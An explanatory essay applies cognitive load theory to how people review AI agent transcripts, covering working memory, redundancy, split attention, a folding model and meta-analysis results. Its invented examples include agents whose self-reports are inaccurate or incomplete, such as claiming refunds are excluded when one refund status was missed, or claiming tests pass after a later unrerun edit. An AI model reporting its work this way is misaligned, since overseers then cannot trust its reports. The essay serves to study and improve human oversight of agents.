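# Cognitive load theory and how much of an AI agent transcript a person can review

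## Agent transcripts, human reviewers and the limits of working memory

Cognitive load theory is a theory of instruction that John Sweller, of the University of New South Wales, and his collaborators have developed since the 1980s. Working memory can hold and process only a small amount of information at one time, and the theory derives rules for designing lessons, diagrams and textbooks from this limit. One rule is to remove whatever the learner does not need, which *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, 2021) sets out for teachers and designers.

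AI agents now also produce long, repetitive material. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Software records the steps, and a person often has to check the record for mistakes. Applying the classroom rule would mean shortening the record. But the experiments behind that rule mostly tested what learners understood after studying correct material, while a reviewer studies material that may be wrong and does not know where.

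### What a transcript contains

Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide such a record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. The execution is a loop in which the model writes something, usually calls a tool, and uses the result in its next step. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grade.

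In an invented example of an agent run, a shop's monthly sales figure is too high because it includes refunded orders.

1. The user asks the agent to leave refunded orders out of the monthly sales figure.
2. The agent writes a plan: find the code that adds up the sales, exclude refunds, run the tests.
3. It opens the file that defines an order. The transcript now holds all 140 lines of that file. One line lists the statuses an order can have: "paid", "refunded" and "refunded_by_staff", the last for refunds that employees enter by hand.
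4. It opens the file that adds up the sales, another 90 lines.
5. It edits this second file so that the sum skips every order with the status "refunded".
6. It runs the test command, and the test program prints 14 lines, one for each test, all of them passes.
7. It ends with a self-report, its own account of what it did: refunded orders no longer count towards monthly sales, and all tests pass.

The edit is wrong because refunds that employees entered by hand have their own status, so the sum still includes those orders. No test covers such an order, so the error is a silent defect, meaning that it triggers no visible failure. The self-report describes the tests correctly but not the refunds. To find the error, a reviewer has to combine the request in step 1, one of the 140 lines in step 3 and the edit in step 5.

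This transcript is very short. Kirgis and colleagues describe loops that run from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures in search agents, the average failed run contained 73.1 messages and about 65,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Few people read the raw record. Most read a trace instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as the information an interface gives the user about the agent's progress, such as planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Anthropic's guide uses "trace" as a synonym for "transcript", but the two can differ considerably. For example, an interface might show steps 1, 5 and 7 of the shop run and collapse the rest.

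A reviewer could also ignore the transcript and check only the result, which is sometimes better. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In other cases, the result is not enough. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent may have understood a bug and fixed it, or may have copied the fix from the project's version history, and it would get the same pass mark either way.

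### Watching, approving and reviewing

People oversee agents in at least three ways, and each makes a different demand on memory. Magentic-UI, the research system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, supports all three. It shows a live view of the browser while the agent works, stops for approval before an action the user could not reverse, and presents a final answer with a summary of the process for the user to verify.

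Someone who watches an agent live sees each step in context, but has to be looking at the right moment. In one of the study's tasks, the agent priced aquarium passes on the assumption that the family did not live in Washington State. Two of twelve participants noticed. The system had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching. Approving a single action involves much less reading, though the user may have to recover the context to understand it.

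Reviewing a finished run is the main case here, and probably matters most as runs get longer. Eight of the twelve participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked and then come back. When they returned, they had the whole record and as much time as they wanted, but they had lost track of what the agent was doing. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Most of the group found the reasoning text, plans and screenshots verbose or repetitive.

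*From Review to Reuse* (2026), another study of people checking completed agent work, sorts their actions into output checks, workflow checks and cross-checks, which participants often combined. In one of its tasks, the agent made an error much like the one in the shop. It read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old reviews before writing to the sheet. Reading and writing were both sensible steps, but the agent failed to connect them.

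### Catch rate, misses and false alarms

Researchers have to define an error before they can measure how well a person reviews a transcript, because an agent can reach a dead end without making a mistake. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined failed runs of web-browsing agents for the "first consequential error", meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially lowered the chance of finishing the task within the remaining actions. They did not mark harmless exploration as an error.

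The catch rate is the share of known errors that a reviewer finds. An error the reviewer doesn't find is a miss. A false alarm is correct work that the reviewer marks as wrong. Suppose three people each review the same 100 agent runs, of which 10 contain an error and 90 are correct.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | Misses | False alarms (of 90) | Catch rate | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
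| Reads each run with care | 7 | 3 | 9 | 70% | 88 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 10 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 90 |

The reviewer who rejects every run has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because the verdict is the same whether or not a run contains an error. Somebody else would still have to find the 90 good runs. The number of correct verdicts is no better as a single measure. Errors are rare in this example, so the reviewer who accepts every run without reading it scores higher than the one who reads.

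An experiment on reviewers should include both faulty and correct work and report the results for each separately. Otherwise, an interface that only makes people more suspicious will look like one that helps them tell faulty work from correct work. Anthropic likewise advises testing agents on both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported results for correct and wrong answers separately in a small exploratory study. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps were right about 92% of the correct answers but only 39% of the wrong ones, a gap mostly hidden by the pooled figure of 57%.

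### Working memory, long-term memory and chunks

Working memory holds a few recent items while a person thinks about them. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of the field, gives their duration as about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory is the lasting store of what a person knows. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, treat that store as unlimited and base cognitive load theory on how it relates to working memory. They argue that the tight limits of working memory apply to information that is new to the person, and effectively disappear when the person draws on organised knowledge from long-term memory.

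The best-known figure for the capacity of working memory is seven, from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*, explains that Miller was counting chunks, pieces of information that a person remembers as single units. The string FBICIAUSA has nine letters, but someone who knows the two agencies and the country has only three chunks to remember. Later research lowered the number, and Cowan puts it at about three for adults who have to attend to a whole set of items at once. He also quotes an email in which Miller wrote that he had known in 1954 of a measure of memory span that gave only about four.

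The number also depends on the test. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a paper on working-memory capacity, describes experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse a list of words recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair. But when a task required strict order, people did about equally well on eight single words and on four learned pairs, as if the limit were eight words, paired or not.

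Psychologists also disagree about what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views. One is that memory has around four slots, each of which holds an item precisely, and that any further items are lost. The other is that memory is a shared resource with no fixed number of items, so each addition makes the memory of every item less exact. On the first view, a reviewer of the shop run might forget the third status altogether. On the second, they might remember only that the file mentioned refunds.

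Chess research shows that expertise makes chunks larger. In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson showed players a position of about 25 pieces for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. They counted pieces as one chunk when a player placed them less than two seconds apart. On positions from real games, masters replaced 70% of the pieces correctly, intermediate club players 45% and novices 17%. When the pieces were placed at random, masters fell to 22% and novices only to 14%. On a computer display, the largest chunk in a game position averaged about 15 pieces for masters and 6 for novices, yet masters, like novices, recalled fewer than three chunks. Each group had only four players, but the result fits many earlier chess studies. It also qualifies the claim that limits disappear with knowledge, because the masters still held only a few chunks in mind, though each contained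 far more.

For this reason nobody can convert "three or four chunks" into a number of words or lines. An experienced programmer may take in the loop that adds up the shop's sales as a single familiar unit, while a beginner has to work through it symbol by symbol. The limit applies to how much a reviewer can relate at one moment, not to the total they can review, since the transcript stays on the screen and they can scroll back, search and take notes. To connect step 5 with a line from step 3, a reviewer must still have that line in mind or think of going back for it.

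### Intrinsic load, extraneous load and element interactivity

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, estimate it by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a person must hold in mind together to understand something. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about the symbol for chlorine. The periodic table is difficult to learn because it contains many such facts, but by their definition it is not complex, because the facts do not interact.

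Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material. Chen and colleagues give the example of solving a/b = c for a. The student multiplies both sides by b, which gives ab/b = cb, then cancels b on the left to get a = cb. They count every symbol and operation along the way, for a total of 28 elements, all of which a novice has to relate to one another. For an expert who already has the whole solution in long-term memory, the count is 1.

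Extraneous load comes from how material is presented. If a geometry solution is printed as a block of text beside the diagram, the student has to read the name of an angle, find it in the figure, and remember it while going back for the next. One estimate is 8 elements for that layout, compared with 2 when the steps are printed inside the diagram. Researchers call the harm from such a layout the split-attention effect, and the harm from needless repetition the redundancy effect.

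Many accounts add a third kind, germane load, which is the effort of learning itself. In 1998 Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas counted it toward the total load and held that it replaced extraneous load when better design reduced the latter. The total should then have stayed the same, but numerous experiments found that it fell. In 2019 Sweller and colleagues redefined germane load as the working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic part of the task, and stopped treating it as a separate load. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* also counts only two additive sources, and quotes the researcher Slava Kalyuga's view that the third concept may be redundant.

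For reviewing transcripts, the useful distinction is between how much information there is and how much its parts interact. An agent that looks up the prices of 200 products leaves a long record, but the reviewer can check each price by itself. The shop run is much shorter, but its one error involves three separate entries. This difference would be hard to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are estimates, because they depend on what the person already knows, and that most of their examples come from well-structured tasks such as mathematics.

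### A question about length and a question about cutting

How much of a transcript a person can review is two questions. The first is whether the theory gives a length, in lines, steps or minutes, at which reviewers begin to miss errors. The capacity figures are in chunks, and the size of a chunk depends on the reviewer, so a length would have to come from another part of the theory or from measurements of people at work.

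The second question is whether removing material raises the catch rate without a matching rise in false alarms. Whether a threshold exists doesn't settle this, because the effect depends on what the designer removes. In the shop run, the obvious candidate for removal is the 140-line file in step 3, which the agent read but never changed. Hiding it would shorten the trace by more than half, but would also hide the only line that shows the edit is incomplete.

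## What the theory claims, and what follows for checking a transcript

The advice to cut repetitive material rests on the redundancy effect, which occurs only under certain conditions. Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Factors Moderating the Redundancy Effect in Multimedia Learning*, describes it for sources of information that a learner can understand separately. His example is a text that re-describes a diagram that is already clear. For instance, a diagram of blood circulation might have an arrow from the left ventricle to the aorta, with the sentence "Blood flows from the left ventricle into the aorta" beside it. A student who understands the arrow gains nothing from the sentence, but will probably read it anyway and look for the part of the diagram it refers to. That takes up working memory, so the designer should leave the sentence out.

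The split-attention effect also involves two sources on one page, but here the learner can't understand either one alone. In geometry, the statement "angle ABC equals angle XYZ" means nothing without the figure, and the figure by itself doesn't show that the angles are equal. The remedy is to join the two, because the learner couldn't follow the lesson if either were left out.

A designer therefore has to ask whether the person can understand each source alone. If so, the second source is redundant and the designer should remove it. If the person needs both, the designer should join them. Joining a redundant text to its diagram makes the text harder to ignore, and deleting a necessary source removes part of the content.

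Cognitive load theorists also use "redundant" in a wider sense, for anything the learner doesn't need. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, by Trypke, Stebner and Wirth, distinguishes "the same" information, which repeats something relevant, from "unnecessary" information such as background music. The theorists advise removing both, although the 63 studies reviewed in the paper had mixed results. In a transcript, software can establish that two passages are identical, but judging a passage unnecessary requires some view of what the reader is trying to do.

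Kalyuga lists several conditions that weaken the effect. If the material is simple, the learner has capacity to spare and the repetition does little harm. The effect also shrinks when learners set their own pace, and it depends on what they already know, because an explanation that a beginner needs can burden an expert. Someone who reviews a finished run usually sets their own pace, and if they are checking the prices of 200 products one at a time, the material is also simple. In that case, the theory itself gives little reason to expect much from cutting the repetition. Cutting it is more likely to help a reviewer who is short of time and has to hold several entries in mind together.

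### A self-report beside the log of commands

In the shop run, the test program printed 14 lines, all passes, and the agent claimed in its self-report that all tests pass. A reader can learn the result from either the log or the self-report alone, so by the test above, one of them is redundant. The theory doesn't settle which one to remove, but a designer would probably keep the self-report because it is shorter. That is reasonable for a user who trusts the agent and wants to know what happened.

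If the user instead wants to know whether the claim is true, they have to compare the self-report with the log. This is a case of split attention, and the remedy is to print the 14 lines directly under the claim. The same two texts fall under opposite rules depending on the reader's question, which is consistent with the theory because both definitions refer to what a person has to understand. A designer who considers only whether the texts match will apply the wrong rule when the user is checking a claim.

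Combining two sources helps only if they are the right ones. Suppose the agent ran the tests, saw 14 passes, then made another edit without rerunning them. The claim that all tests pass would still match the log, but nobody would know whether the final code passes. To notice this, the reviewer also needs the order of events. A trace that showed the claim beside the log but left out the later edit would make the error harder to find than it was in the raw transcript.

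The other claim in the self-report, that refunded orders no longer count towards sales, is a clearer case of split attention. The edit and the list of statuses each look fine to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other. The theory explains well why a reviewer misses this error, and it suggests a good remedy, which is to print the three statuses next to the edit so that the error is fairly easy to see. But a person or program must first know that the two items belong together, and working that out is most of the review.

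### Why the redundancy effect gives no length

Element interactivity has little to do with the length of the material. In their paper on task complexity, Chen and colleagues count 15 interacting elements in the three short lines that solve 3x = 9. They count at least 16 in a passage of more than 150 words about a rare genetic syndrome, counting ideas rather than symbols. They give a count of 1 to memorising the formula sin(A+B) = sin(A)cos(B) + cos(A)sin(B), because they assume a student can memorise each part without reference to the others.

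This way of counting does not measure pages or steps. The redundancy effect concerns how sources relate to each other and does not account for their total length, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether 50 steps are too many.

The theory also leaves out time. In *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, de Jong (2009) notes that "load" over a period of work could mean the load at one instant, the peak, the average, or the accumulated total. He argues that only the load at an instant matters for the theory, because its central claim is that learning suffers when demand exceeds available capacity. On that reading, a person could work for hours at a moderate load without ever being overloaded. The usual questionnaires don't help, because it is unclear whether people take the time they spent into account. A rating of 5 out of 9 after five minutes may not mean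 the same as a 5 after ten.

De Jong also points out that people outside the laboratory can avoid overload by writing down intermediate results and, when there is no time pressure, by doing the parts of a task one after another. Experimenters have often prevented both. He thinks the theory applies best to complex tasks that leave no time for these strategies, such as flying a fighter plane. Someone who watches an agent live and must intervene at the right moment is in a somewhat similar position, whereas someone who reads the finished transcript can go through it in parts and take notes.

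Kalyuga's list of conditions includes length only in the narrow case where learners hear and read a long technical text at the same time without a break. They may have to reconcile too many elements before the next ones arrive. Short segments with pauses let them absorb one part before the next begins. This limit concerns speech, which disappears as soon as it is spoken. Most of the reason for it does not apply to a transcript, which stays on the screen.

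Length probably also matters because reviewers have to search for the entries to compare. The shop run has 7 steps, which can form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. A run of 73 messages, about the average in the SearchAuditor study, can form 2,628 pairs and 62,196 groups of three. Reviewers compare only the entries that seem to belong together. Each comparison still involves only two or three entries, so the demand on working memory at any moment need not grow with the transcript. A reviewer who is never overloaded could still miss an error in a long transcript because they never made the right comparison. Cognitive load theory may still explain some misses, but predicting the effect of length would also require an account of how people search.

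### Depletion after sustained effort

*Extending Cognitive Load Theory to Incorporate Working Memory Resource Depletion* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) proposed that mental effort temporarily reduces working memory capacity and that rest restores it. The theory had previously treated each person's capacity as fixed, except for the large effect of what the person already knows. If capacity shrinks with work, a trace that is manageable at the start of a review could become too much later on, so length would matter after all.

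The proposal drew on earlier experiments outside education. In one, people who had to write a story without the letters "a" or "n" did worse on a later working memory test than people who wrote without this restriction. Other experiments suggested that the depletion is specific to the kind of material. Ignoring distracting words impaired a later memory test with words but not one with arrows, and the reverse was true for ignoring arrows.

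Chen and colleagues then tested the idea on schoolchildren in Chengdu, China. In the first experiment, one class of ten-year-olds spent 15 minutes learning to add fractions and took a working memory test immediately afterwards. Another class did the same work in three five-minute lessons on separate days and took the test on the fourth day. In the test, pupils saw equations one at a time, judged whether each was correct, and tried to remember its first digit. The class that had worked without a break recalled 47% of the digits and judged 80% of the equations correctly. The other class recalled 78% of the digits and judged 91% of the equations correctly.

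These differences are large, but two flaws weaken the evidence. Only one class followed each schedule, and the classes may have differed from the start. The researchers also excluded 31 of the 85 pupils for writing the digits down instead of remembering them. The second experiment fixed both problems. Two classes of eleven-year-olds swapped schedules after a week, and nobody could write anything until the equations had gone. Pupils again did worse on the equations after continuous work (66% against 80% in the first week, 77% against 84% in the second). The difference in digit recall, one of the two memory measures, did not replicate. There was no significant difference overall, and in the first week the pupils who had worked continuously recalled more (62% against 51%).

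Later results are also mixed. In four experiments with 341 participants, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal*, found depletion when less knowledgeable learners studied complex material, but not when more knowledgeable learners studied the same material. Chan, Chen and Paas (2025), in *The role of mental rehearsal and working memory resource depletion*, ran one experiment with simpler material and one with complex material. In both, learners did better with breaks but showed no depletion. The researchers suggest that the learners may have known enough to keep the load down, and that breaks help mainly because people go over the material in their heads. Other researchers have questioned how the theorists defined their terms and selected the studies behind the depletion account. Chen, Paas and Sweller answer these objections in *Reply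 to Sana et al.’s (2022) commentary on rest-from-deliberate-learning*, and describe their original proposal as a possible explanation for some of the data on breaks.

Even if the account is right, it doesn't set a numerical limit on review. The 2018 paper lists as open questions how much effort it takes to deplete working memory, for how long, and how quickly rest reverses it. Fifteen minutes was the only length of unbroken lesson tested, so it shouldn't be read as the limit. Researchers would have to test people after several different periods of work to find a threshold. The threshold would be in minutes of effort and would vary with the difficulty of the material and the reader's knowledge, so it wouldn't convert into a number of steps. At most, the account supports the prediction that a reviewer who doesn't know the code well, and who has been relating many entries to one another for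 some time, should get worse and should benefit from a break. That seems plausible, though the 2025 results make it less certain.

### Repetition that reveals errors

A student who sees the sentence about the aorta beside the arrow can assume that the two agree, because the textbook's author has made sure of it. Comparing them is therefore wasted effort. In Kalyuga's explanation of the redundancy effect, learners have to coordinate the two sources and search for connections between them, which adds load without contributing to learning. A reviewer's task is to compare the self-report with the log, because they may disagree.

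Engineers add repetition to make errors detectable, and the parity bit is the simplest example. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the seven binary digits 1011001, which contain four ones. The sender adds an eighth digit, in this case 0, to make the total number of ones even. If interference changes one digit, the receiver will count an odd number of ones and know that something went wrong. Without the eighth digit, the receiver couldn't detect the error, because all 128 possible strings of seven digits are legitimate messages. The eighth digit doubles the number of possible strings to 256, but only 128 of them are legitimate, and changing any one digit of a legitimate string produces an illegitimate one.

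Someone who already has the correct message doesn't need the parity bit, since they could work it out from the other seven digits. A designer who followed the rule for lessons would cut it first. The message would be just as easy to understand, but the receiver would lose the only means of noticing damage. Even with the parity bit, two changed digits cancel each other out, and an odd count doesn't show which digit is wrong.

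A parity bit can reveal damage to a string only because the sender computes it before the damage happens. If the receiver computed it from the string that arrived, it would match whether or not the string was damaged, because a record derived entirely from another can't reveal an error in its source.

Transcripts contain both kinds of repetition. Suppose the agent in the shop run states three times that all tests pass: in a progress message, in a note attached to the code change, and in its self-report. All three statements come from the agent, so if it is mistaken, all three are wrong. An interface can show one and drop the others without loss. The test log is different because a separate program produced it. If agents wrongly report passing tests in 10 runs out of 100, comparing the self-report with an accurate log would uncover all 10, while comparing it with the agent's progress message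 would uncover none.

Whether a second record is independent depends on the error. The test log is good evidence about whether the tests passed, but it contains nothing about refunds that employees entered by hand, because no test covers them. If the agent had written the tests itself, a misunderstanding about refunds would probably have affected both the edit and the tests, so passing tests would be weak evidence that the edit handled refunds correctly. The list of statuses is useful because somebody wrote it before the agent started, without knowing how the agent would interpret the request.

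This suggests that exact repeats are safe to cut. If an agent opens a file in step 3 and again later, software can compare the two versions character by character and, if they match, replace the second with a line stating that the file is the same as in step 3. The reviewer can still see that the agent reopened the file, and loses only a duplicate of its text. The redundancy effect gives some reason to think that removing the duplicate helps the reviewer. This argument doesn't apply to summaries, because the model that writes a summary selects what to include.

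### Deciding what is extraneous

Most of what a designer would like to remove from a transcript is material that seems irrelevant rather than duplicated, and relevance depends on the goal. De Jong gives examples from research on learning. In one study, some students spent extra time working out the underlying structure of a set of problems. Such effort normally counts as valuable, but it didn't help with the problems on the test, so the researchers classed it as extraneous. In another study, a navigation map for a hypertext could help or burden students, depending on what they used it for.

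A teacher can deal with this by deciding in advance what the students should learn and marking the lines they need in a textbook chapter. A reviewer has to find any errors, and which lines they need depends on where those errors are. In the shop run, they need one line of the 140-line file. If the agent had handled refunds correctly but accidentally removed shipping costs from the sum, the whole file would be irrelevant. Nobody can remove all the lines the reviewer doesn't need without already knowing the error, and someone who knew it wouldn't need a reviewer to find it.

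Chen and colleagues, writing on cognitive load theory, compare students who study a worked solution with students who solve the same problem unaided. Every line of a worked solution leads to the answer, so students can look at a few elements at a time and ignore the others. Students who work unaided can't tell which elements are relevant until they reach the answer, so they spend effort on dead ends. A person reviewing a transcript is closer to the position of the unaided student. The transcript sets out the steps in order and finishes with a result, as a worked solution does, but the reviewer can't rely on any of the steps. Cognitive load theorists recommend giving novices a worked solution in place of the problem, but this isn't possible for a reviewer, because nobody has a solution that is known to be right.

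De Jong also objects more broadly that much of the research is circular. Many studies didn't measure cognitive load. Researchers inferred from low test scores that the load must have been too high, then used the load to explain the low scores. Having several types of load made this easier, because researchers could call additional load germane if students did better and extraneous if they did worse. De Jong concludes that the theory is hard or even impossible to falsify.

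Asking people to rate their effort only partly solves the problem, because the ratings have no fixed meaning. De Jong found one study in which the most successful condition averaged about 3 on a seven-point load scale, and another in which the least successful averaged 2.5. He adds that nobody knows which rating corresponds to overload, so every group in an experiment may have been overloaded.

A designer could easily make the same mistake with transcripts by removing some content, then calling it extraneous if reviewers caught more errors and essential if they caught fewer. The theory would not have predicted either result, because the designer would have chosen the label after seeing it.

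The theorists have a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, which carries less weight now than it did in 2009. *Measuring cognitive load* (Sweller, 2018), a commentary on a study that used an ultrasound simulator, discusses how to measure load independently of performance on the task. Researchers can also estimate load before an experiment by counting interacting elements. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to four experiments that Sweller and Chandler published in 1994, on people learning to use computer programs. Split attention and redundancy had large effects where the count was high and none where it was low, a prediction that could have failed. Sweller and colleagues have also stopped treating germane load as a separate source of load, which leaves less room for explanations after the fact.

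A researcher who plants an error in a transcript can also count in advance how many entries it involves. The error in the shop run involves three entries, and the researcher could plant others that are visible in a single entry. The theory would then predict that repetition lowers the catch rate more for errors that involve three entries. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences in their counts are unlikely to show up in results, so the difference between one entry and three may be too small. In everyday use, nobody can do the count because nobody knows where the error is, or whether there is one.

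### A simple model of folding

Folding away part of a transcript may make evidence in the rest easier to notice, but it may also hide evidence. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these two effects combine. The model doesn't come from the literature on cognitive load.

Suppose that an interface shows some steps in full and folds the others, so that the reviewer sees only their titles until they click. Assume also that the evidence for each error is in a single step. Then three quantities matter:

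- s is the share of errors whose evidence stays visible.
- o is the chance that the reviewer opens the right step when the evidence is in a folded one.
- d is the chance that the reviewer notices the evidence once it is on the screen.

The evidence reaches the screen either because it was visible from the start or because the reviewer opened the right step. This gives:

catch rate = d × [s + (1 − s) × o]

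Suppose d is 0.4 in the full view, where there is a lot to read, and 0.6 in the folded view, where there is less. The full view shows everything, so s is 1 and the catch rate is d, or 0.4. In the folded view, suppose only half of the errors have their evidence in view, so s is 0.5. If the reviewer opens the right step one time in five (o = 0.2), the catch rate is 0.6 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2] = 0.36, which is worse than the full view. If they open it half the time, the catch rate is 0.6 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5] = 0.45, which is better. The two views have the same catch rate when o = 1/3.

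Other values of s give the following catch rates, again with d at 0.6. For comparison, the full view gives 0.40.

| Share of errors with evidence in view (s) | Reviewer never opens the right step (o = 0) | o = 0.2 | o = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The column for o = 0 also covers an interface that deletes the steps instead of folding them. With these numbers, deletion still beats the full view if the evidence for more than two thirds of the errors stays visible. Deleting steps can therefore be acceptable if the designer can predict fairly well where the evidence will be.

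The redundancy effect applies only to d. It is a reason to expect d to rise when there is less on the screen, but it doesn't predict by how much. s depends on which steps the designer folds and what kinds of errors agents make. o depends largely on whether anything prompts the reviewer to look. A title such as "Read the order file (140 lines)" doesn't suggest a problem, so a reviewer who has no suspicions has little reason to click on it.

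The model leaves out some things that could matter. Each step the reviewer opens puts more text back on the screen, so d should fall as the reviewer opens more steps. The model also omits false alarms, although a reviewer might well reject correct work because the evidence for it was folded away.

The assumption that all the evidence is in one step also favours folding. To find the error in the shop run, a reviewer needs three entries. If each has an 80% chance of staying in view, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is about 51%. The theory predicts that a less crowded screen helps most with errors that involve several entries, but folding is also most likely to hide part of the evidence for those errors.

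## Experiments on learners: when repetition hurts and when it helps

Cognitive load theorists have done experiments, mostly on learners, to measure how much people gain from having less on the screen.

*Cognitive Load Theory and the Format of Instruction* (Chandler and Sweller, 1991) reported six experiments with lessons in electrical engineering and biology. The first compared two layouts over three months of industrial training, using diagrams and text that made no sense without each other. One group had the usual layout, with the text apart from the diagram. The other group had the text inside the diagram and did better throughout. In the second experiment, people could understand the material without combining the sources, and integrating them made no difference.

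In experiments three to five, Chandler and Sweller added explanatory text to material that was clear without it. The text made learning worse, even when it was inside the diagram. One of the lessons showed how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body. Trypke and colleagues report in their literature review that, in the fourth and fifth experiments, people who studied only the diagram outperformed those who also studied the text. For the sixth experiment, Chandler and Sweller reorganised the material so that no part made sense alone, and integrating the parts helped again.

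The sixth experiment makes the series more convincing because the right remedy changed with the material, as the theory predicts. If people simply learned better from less text, deletion would always be the right remedy.

It also matters which source the designer keeps. In a 1993 experiment on primary school geometry by Bobis, Sweller and Cooper, pupils learned more from a diagram alone than from a diagram with text. But pupils who had only the text did about as well as those who had both, even though the two sources overlapped by the same amount in both comparisons.

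### Repetition on the page and in speech

Trypke and colleagues found 63 suitable studies published between 1991 and 2021 and sorted them by which sources each study combined. Eleven combined written text with a picture or animation, the combination most like a trace on a screen because learners had to take in both by eye. Learners did worse with the repeated material in six of these studies and better on at least some measures in three. For example, people who had screenshots beside a text outperformed people who had only the text. The other two studies used pictures or text unrelated to the lesson, which learners seemed able to ignore.

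Repetition did more harm than unrelated material in a 2010 experiment on children's reading by Torcasio and Sweller. The children did worse when the pictures showed what the text described than when the pictures were uninformative. Trypke and colleagues report the explanation that children could ignore a picture unrelated to the text. A reviewer can likewise ignore a progress bar from a software installation, but can't safely ignore a list of order statuses, because it might matter.

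Seven studies added written text to speech. Learners benefited in five and did worse in two. In one of the five, only the older participants, whose average age was 72, benefited. The researchers suggested that the text made up for a decline in working memory.

Most of the evidence is harder to use because much of the literature on redundancy doesn't record how much of the content was redundant. In 44 studies, researchers added written text to a picture or animation that already had a spoken commentary, and the results were mixed. Only three of these studies reported whether the picture also repeated the words. Trypke and colleagues couldn't inspect the lessons themselves, so they had to rely on each study's description of the overlap.

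The literature review nevertheless concludes that repeated content can help beginners. The direct evidence is four experiments from two papers, all combining a picture or animation with speech. Beginners clearly benefited in two of the experiments and did about equally well either way in another. *Different types of redundancy and their effect on learning and cognitive load* (Albers, Trypke and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea more directly with 46 university students. It separately varied whether the content overlapped and how the lesson presented it to eye and ear. Overlapping content improved learning and lowered cognitive load, while an inefficient combination of presentation formats worsened learning and raised the load.

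A cognitive load theorist could reply that an explanation that helps a beginner isn't redundant for that person. But then a designer would need to know what each reader understands before deciding what to cut.

### Sizes of the effects

*Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) combines the results of earlier meta-analyses, covering 29 literature reviews with 1,189 studies. It reports each effect as Hedges's g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.3 is a gain of 3 points.

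The last column of the table converts g into the percentage of learners without the change who would score lower than the average learner with it. This assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. A value of 50% means no effect.

| Change to the lesson | g | 95% confidence interval | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put related material together, in space or time | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.82 | 77% |
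| Put related material together in space | 0.63 | 0.55 to 0.71 | 74% |
| Add cues such as arrows or highlighting | 0.43 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 67% |
| Remove interesting but irrelevant details | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 63% |
| Add written words to speech | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 | 61% |
| Add speech to written text | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 48% |

Putting related material together, the remedy for split attention, has about twice the effect of removing irrelevant details. A designer who can do only one has some reason to choose the layout change, which also doesn't hide anything.

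The figure for irrelevant details seems to conflict with the finding that children could ignore unrelated pictures. The difference is probably that these details, which include entertaining stories and images, are interesting. Eye-tracking studies found that they drew attention away from the main content. Removing details that stayed on the screen helped more (g = 0.43) than removing details that passed by (g = 0.12, which could be chance). Irrelevant material in a transcript stays on the screen, but most of it is dull, so it isn't clear whether it would distract a reviewer or be easy to ignore.

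The last two rows, the only ones about repetition, come from *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Adesope and Nesbit, 2012), a meta-analysis of 57 studies. Learners who read a text while hearing it did better than those who only heard it, but no better than those who only read it. The benefit over listening alone appeared mainly for beginners, in lessons without pictures, and when learners couldn't control the pace. Showing a few key terms worked better than showing every word, and accounted for much of the benefit.

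Noetel and colleagues suggest that listeners can't easily go back to something they missed, while readers can. If so, the written words helped because they stayed available, and the repetition itself contributed little. A reviewer already has a written record, so the closest comparison is probably the last row, where adding a spoken version of the same words made almost no difference. The comparison is loose because the added version was speech. The overview has no pooled figure for written text that repeats a diagram, which is what Chandler and Sweller tested.

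Across all the design principles, the average effect was larger for complex material (0.70) than for simple material (0.20), although this comparison rests on only four pooled results. The average effect was also larger when the lesson set the pace (0.41) than when learners did (0.27). Someone reviewing a finished run sets their own pace, so 0.27 is the better guess for them.

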